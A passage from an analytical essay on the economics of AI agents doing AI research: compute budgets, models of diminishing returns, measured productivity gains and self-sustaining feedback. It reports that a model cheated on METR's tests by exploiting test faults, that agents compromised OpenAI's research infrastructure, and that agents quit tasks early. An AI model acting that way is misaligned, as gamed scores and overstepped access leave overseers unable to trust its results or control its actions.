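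The agents also used far more experiment compute than people did. Two prolific human contributors told METR that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, about 25 between them. One said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, so a single $10,000 run could use as much compute as both people had used for all their records, and produce one or two contributions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many of the human records date from when improvements were easier to find, and METR had given the agents constant access to 32 chips. But it is the clearest evidence so far that AI researchers waste experiment compute when it is freely available.

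Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation. Improvements are like apples on a tree, and an agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower ones. Let *λ* be the share within its reach, *x* the money spent on people, *y* the money spent on agents, and *p* and *q* the rates at which each finds improvements. The share of improvements still to be found is

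*λ* × e^(−*px* − *qy*) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*px*).

The first term is what remains within the agent's reach, which both can pick, and the second is what only people can. If the agent finds the early improvements more cheaply, the company should spend on it first, until the next dollar would achieve as much with a person. That happens when

*y* = (1/*q*) × ln[*λ*(*q* − *p*) / ((1 − *λ*)*p*)].

All further money should go to people. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because few of the improvements it can find are left.

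Suppose that people would find 63 percent of the remaining improvements for $1 million, so *p* is 1 per million dollars.

| Share within the agent's reach | Agent's speed per dollar, relative to people | Spending on the agent before switching to people |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 times | $135,000 |
| 30% | 20 times | $105,000 |
| 60% | 10 times | $260,000 |
| 90% | 10 times | $439,000 |

An agent that becomes twice as fast gets less money, because it finds the improvements within its reach sooner. An agent that can reach twice as many improvements gets nearly twice as much money. So if this model is right, a more competent AI researcher gets more compute mainly when it can make new kinds of discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty don't account for the scarcity of experiment compute. Doing so would presumably strengthen the case for stopping early, since an agent that keeps searching after it has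 found the improvements it can reach also uses chips that other experiments need.

The model assumes that agents reach a limit on what they can do instead of gradually becoming more expensive, and some evidence supports this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, had asked whether the cost of running agents was rising faster than the length of the tasks they could do. If so, part of their apparent progress would come from higher spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found no such trend in METR's data. Successive AI models did not cost more relative to a person on tasks at the limit of their abilities, and the length of tasks they could do kept doubling about every three months even when Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost. The finding covers only inference, so it doesn't show that the experiments agents design are good value.

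Cunningham (2026) concludes in *Expenditure on Agents* that if agents do a task either cheaply or not at all, their most valuable uses take little money and further spending achieves little. Suppose that spending one percent more on agents adds only 0.2 percent to the value of their work. A company that spends the best amount then gets an average of $5 of value per dollar. It could trust its agents completely and still give them a small budget, which makes it harder to measure trust by budgets.

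The point at which agents stop making progress also shifts as models improve. In METR's 2024 tests on RE-Bench, agents outperformed human experts when given two hours for a task, but the experts gained more from extra time. By 2026 the better models were still finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation to find improvements that the previous one couldn't, so a company would have to revise its agents' budgets with every release.

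### When a high score is no evidence of skill

A model's competence is harder to judge when it cheats on tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden shortcut instead of solving the task.

METR's estimate that the model could handle 71-hour tasks left out the attempts in which it cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gives 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. A research manager deciding how large a project to give the model would face estimates that differ by a factor of 24, depending on how they counted the cheating.

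But the same model behaved differently in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The Opus 4.8 agents also dropped attractive claims that their experiments failed to support, and the researchers found no significant cheating. Perhaps open-ended research gives a model less incentive to cheat than a task with a hidden test does, or perhaps the sample was too small to reveal any. METR notes that a task's wording and the accompanying instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

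AI researchers are most productive per chip-hour on problems that a computer can score. If the score is what tempts them to cheat, they also have the most to gain by cheating on those problems. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 percent of their agents' 1,601 runs for cheating. At that rate, a batch of 50 independent runs has about a 70 percent chance of including at least one with cheating. Because cheating can raise the score, the best-looking result in the batch is more suspect than a typical one.

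Helm-Burger's premise needs a qualification. Competence at research makes waste less likely, but these findings don't suggest that it makes a system more honest, and a more capable system may find more shortcuts.

### What happened to the chips when OpenAI withdrew its trust

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took compute away from its most advanced model because of how its agents had behaved and what they might be able to do. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

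On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing, might have critical cyberattack abilities. The company then allowed work with Astra only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by another 59.2 percent. The chips allotted to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

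These percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as many chips as the Astra class, and that the total for this kind of work fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI also heard from researchers who had found other uses for the compute. Withdrawing trust from one model therefore changed which model the experiments were about but barely reduced the amount of experimentation. Some of the new work was presumably less valuable than what it replaced.

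Banning Astra outside the secure environments was blunter than rejecting a proposal, because researchers could not run an experiment on it there however high the expected value per chip-hour. Regaining trust also took compute. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test improvements in safety and security. In the funding rule's terms, checking temporarily took more compute than the research.

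This episode mainly concerns models in training, not AI researchers requesting their own chips. But the agents that write code and run experiments are built on the same models, so a loss of trust in a model's behavior can affect both its training and its use in research. A company that relied on its newest model for research would lose much more from such a pause than one whose staff could continue with an older model.

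### More proposals for the same chips

Greater trust in AI researchers can worsen a company's shortage of compute, even as it frees its human researchers' time. Suppose a human researcher works 40 hours a week, and each experiment takes four hours to prepare and run, one hour to judge, and 100 chip-hours of compute. The researcher completes eight experiments a week, which use 800 chip-hours.

An AI researcher then takes over preparing and running the experiments. If the number of experiments stays at eight, the human researcher has 32 hours free. But if the human spent all 40 hours judging experiments, they could supervise 40 of them, which would take 4,000 chip-hours.

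If trust grows until half an hour of judgement per experiment is enough, a researcher running eight experiments frees only another four hours a week. But the number of experiments the researcher could supervise doubles to 80, and the compute needed to run them doubles to 8,000 chip-hours. Each further halving of judgement time frees less time than the last but doubles the potential demand for chips again.

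Pilots help only partly. Piloting all 80 proposals at 10 chip-hours each would use up the original 800 chip-hours and leave nothing for full experiments. At the 53 chip-hours per proposal calculated earlier, the same budget covers about 15 AI proposals, each with a pilot and, where justified, a full experiment. The human researcher then has to choose 15 of the 80, and reading them all takes up some of the time the AI researcher had freed.

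Anthropic similarly reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, have produced far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It observes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute. Because of this and AI's effect on the company's overall speed, the choice of experiments matters more than before.

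More trust in AI researchers means leaders have more requests for chips to consider. If the number of chips is fixed, the company gains only if some of the proposed work is better than the weakest experiments already running.

Today's AI researchers also don't always use the compute they are given. The Opus 4.8 agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left most of their inference budgets unused, even though they were instructed to use them. METR built its software to keep agents working because they often declared a task finished before trying very hard. A company that gave such agents more chips would also have to get them to recognise which of their abandoned ideas deserved a larger experiment.

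## What speed-ups have been measured so far

AI companies used far more AI labour in 2026 than they had a year earlier. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If AI labour can produce a surge in AI research, some of the effect should be visible by now.

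The size of a speed-up depends on what one measures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer with a coding agent writes five times as much code as before, but her useful work only doubles because much of the code is for minor tools. If labour and experiments matter equally and the lab has no more chips than before, doubling everyone's useful work raises research effort by about 40 percent. Capabilities then improve perhaps 20 percent faster, because part of their growth comes from larger training runs. Four people could therefore truthfully describe the same change as a speed-up of 5, 2, 1.4 or 1.2 times.

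### Lines of code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the amount had stayed flat for four years.

The first figure measures who wrote the code, and would be the same if the company produced no more code than before. The second measures the quantity of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but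 without Claude the company would presumably have put up with the errors.

Anthropic also gives each new model a small training program to make as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original program is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. The gains are better evidence that the models have improved at a task with a fixed goal and a clear score.

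### Workers' own estimates

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI. Value is how much more the work is worth to the worker's team or its leaders. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a huge gain in speed, but a small gain in value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

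The median worker surveyed by METR reported a threefold gain in speed from AI. The median gains in value were smaller, from 1.4 to 2 times across three questions. In one of these, METR asked how many copies of the worker, without access to AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median worker put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

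The sample may not be typical, because METR found many participants through its own contacts and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. Some answers also look too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

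METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have remembered METR's experiment in early 2025, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI reduced productivity in that experiment.

METR has had trouble repeating the experiment with newer tools, according to its announcement *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reposted by Conffab. It is hard to time each task when a developer runs several agents at once. More developers also refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Those who remain probably benefit less from it, so the measured speed-up is likely to be too low, whereas surveys probably overstate it.

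The highest widely cited estimate comes from Anthropic's staff. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic published this result in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The company asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude projects they took on only because AI made them easy. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys include such projects anyway. Anthropic also expects the true gain was somewhat lower, though it finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

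The poll did cover far more people than the company's earlier ones, which had fewer than 20 each. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that one of those earlier polls provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of the research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at this level or the one below it, where AI does large portions of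 a task under close direction. None was fully autonomous.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did this work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. One weakness is that Claude graded its own role. Another is that a sample this recent may include many tasks that staff took on only because Claude could do them.

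The index doesn't measure speed either. Suppose the tasks in the 26 percent had once taken 26 percent of the staff's time, and Claude freed all of it. The staff could then do 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as much work. If supervising Claude took half the time saved, they could do 1.15 times as much. Claude's help with the other tasks would add to this, but the index doesn't show by how much.

Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its research as a whole. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August risk report describes its internal research as significantly faster because of AI, but Anthropic does not yet believe the research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is Anthropic's judgement of itself, but it comes closer to measuring research effort than a count of code or a poll about individual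 output.

A gain of less than two times can be consistent with the fourfold gain in productivity that staff had reported five months earlier, because labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to raise total research output less than it raises staff productivity. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, four times the labour and the same experiments make research 2 times as fast if *ρ* is 0, 1.8 times if it is −0.4 and 1.6 times if it is −1. If staff exaggerated and labour only doubled, research is at most 1.4 times as fast for these values of *ρ*.

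Both of Anthropic's figures could therefore be roughly right. The lower one is also weak evidence about whether the pace of research has a ceiling, because a fourfold rise in labour is too small to distinguish between the two cases. However, staff may already have allowed for time spent waiting for experiments when they estimated their output. If so, the formula counts the same bottleneck twice, and the two figures are harder to reconcile.

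### The pace of capability gains

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a nearly steady 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures. Companies widely adopted coding agents during this period, but the trend did not clearly change.

A large surge would be easy to see on this index. From Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for ten times the compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they contribute about 7 points of a yearly rise of about 15. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would then increase the yearly rise to about 22 points, and multiplying the pace by five would increase it to about 44.

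However, a smaller speed-up could be hidden. Suppose that training compute used to grow 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 2.2-fold, together giving a tenfold gain that raised the index by 15 points. If training compute then grew only twofold a year but algorithms improved fivefold, the index would still rise by 15 points. The pace of algorithmic progress would have doubled on a logarithmic scale without visibly changing the trend. This is hard to rule out because, as Cunningham and colleagues report, there is little public data on the compute used to train models since 2024.

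Anthropic argues that AI progress is accelerating, because the length of tasks models can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. But its own examples don't suggest that coding agents caused the change. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The length doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and 3 times in the second. Three models are too few to show a slowdown, but most of the first year, when growth was faster, came before Claude Code existed.

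Even a clear acceleration would not show how much of it came from AI systems doing research. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic does not separate their contribution from the effects of more compute, more data and research led by people.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues put some of these numbers together to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. Their condition is

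*r* × *e* × 6.5 > 1.

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each lasting one percent increase in research effort, *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and 6.5 is the number of index points given earlier. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. With *r* at 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if *e* is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

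Suppose better algorithms raise efficiency by 1 percent, which raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point adds slightly more than 15 percent to research effort, effort rises by 1 percent and eventually raises efficiency by another 1 percent, so the next round is as large as the last. If each point adds less, each round is smaller than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *e* from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the Anthropic poll would suggest, each point added ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other gains.

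| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Size of each round relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 11.7 times | 15% | 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It also describes only staff productivity, which is one part of research effort. If Anthropic's research was less than twice as fast, the gain was at most about 4 percent per point.

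The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. The estimate that algorithms triple in efficiency every year dates from 2024 and covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training. At that rate, if research effort still tripled each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the 9 percent implied by the poll. If instead algorithms tripled in efficiency while research effort grew fivefold a year because of the additional inference, the threshold would rise to about 23 percent. The figure of 6.5 is also less certain if better algorithms help large models more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

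An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. In an invented example, research effort rises 1.5-fold over the first ten points and 2.7-fold over the last six, or about fourfold in total. The gain is then 4 percent per point at first and 17 percent later, so the feedback has already passed the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and the median worker in METR's survey reported a bigger gain in 2026 than in 2025.

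Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research considerably. Suppose each round of improvement is 0.56 times as large as the last, and a company permanently raises its research effort by 1 percent by hiring more people. Without feedback, its algorithms would eventually become 1 percent more efficient. With feedback, they would gain 1 + 0.56 + 0.32 + ..., or about 2.3 percent. A result below the threshold is therefore evidence against runaway progress on fixed inputs, but much weaker evidence against a surge at a company that keeps adding people and chips.

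### What a hundredfold rise in inference implies

OpenAI's figure for coding inference and Anthropic's estimate of its research speed allow another rough check. As an illustration, suppose one company increased its research inference 100-fold and its research effort less than doubled. The elasticity of effort with respect to inference must then have been, on average, less than

ln(2) / ln(100) ≈ 0.15.

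This figure matches the threshold in the previous calculation only by coincidence. Here it means that one percent more inference adds less than 0.15 percent to research effort. If that stayed true, doubling research effort through inference alone would take more than another 100-fold increase in inference.

The main weakness is that the two facts come from different companies. OpenAI may have gained more from its additional inference than Anthropic gained from AI overall. OpenAI also reported a rise in coding inference's share of compute, while its total compute was growing too. If its research compute grew 1.8-fold in those six months, coding inference grew 180-fold and the limit falls to 0.13. More chips also allowed more experiments, and the models improved, so the increase in the quantity of inference didn't cause all of any gain. However, an agent's work in July may not have led to a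 better algorithm by August, so the eventual gain could be larger than what companies have seen so far.

The elasticity probably also changed during the period. The earlier additive formula adds AI and human labour together and gives the total the same weight as experiments. Suppose AI researchers at first do 1 percent as much work as people, then increase their work 100-fold to match them. With experiments unchanged, research effort rises only 1.4-fold, which gives an average elasticity of 0.07. But the elasticity at the end of the period is 0.25, because AI researchers now do half the work. A company that relies on its average over the past six months could therefore underestimate how much extra inference would help now.

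### Why the gain might still be small

Delay is a good explanation for the steady capability index. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so most of the research behind the models released that summer was probably done before AI led much of the company's research. Some results may also never appear in public scores. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and does not plan to release it. But delay is a poorer explanation for Anthropic's own estimate, because that estimate is about how fast research moves inside the company.

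Human review of code, already a bottleneck at Anthropic, may also limit the gain. The company now has an automated reviewer, but a test on past changes suggested that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website, so people still have to look for the rest. Yet engineers are merging eight times as much code despite the need for review, so review can't be the whole explanation. Review may limit research more than engineering, since it is harder to check whether an experiment supports a conclusion than whether a program runs.

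METR's distinction between speed and value suggests that some of the new labour also goes to work of little value, which would keep the gain small even if a company had plenty of chips and reviewers.

Scarce experiments and weak research taste are hard to tell apart, because in both cases a lab can add a lot of AI labour and gain little. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still performs much worse at choosing goals, which suggests that taste is an important limit. One employee said that people currently come up with the ideas and models test them about ten times as fast. If so, adding more agents mainly speeds up testing, which is already fast.

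Adding chips would help to separate the two explanations, because a lab that lacks experiments should then progress faster, while a lab whose AI researchers lack taste should mostly run more poor experiments. In METR's NanoGPT test, agents with constant access to 32 chips still ran out of useful improvements, which suggests a lack of ideas in research on very small models. The answer could be different near the frontier, where one experiment can occupy thousands of chips and even a researcher with excellent taste has to wait for them.
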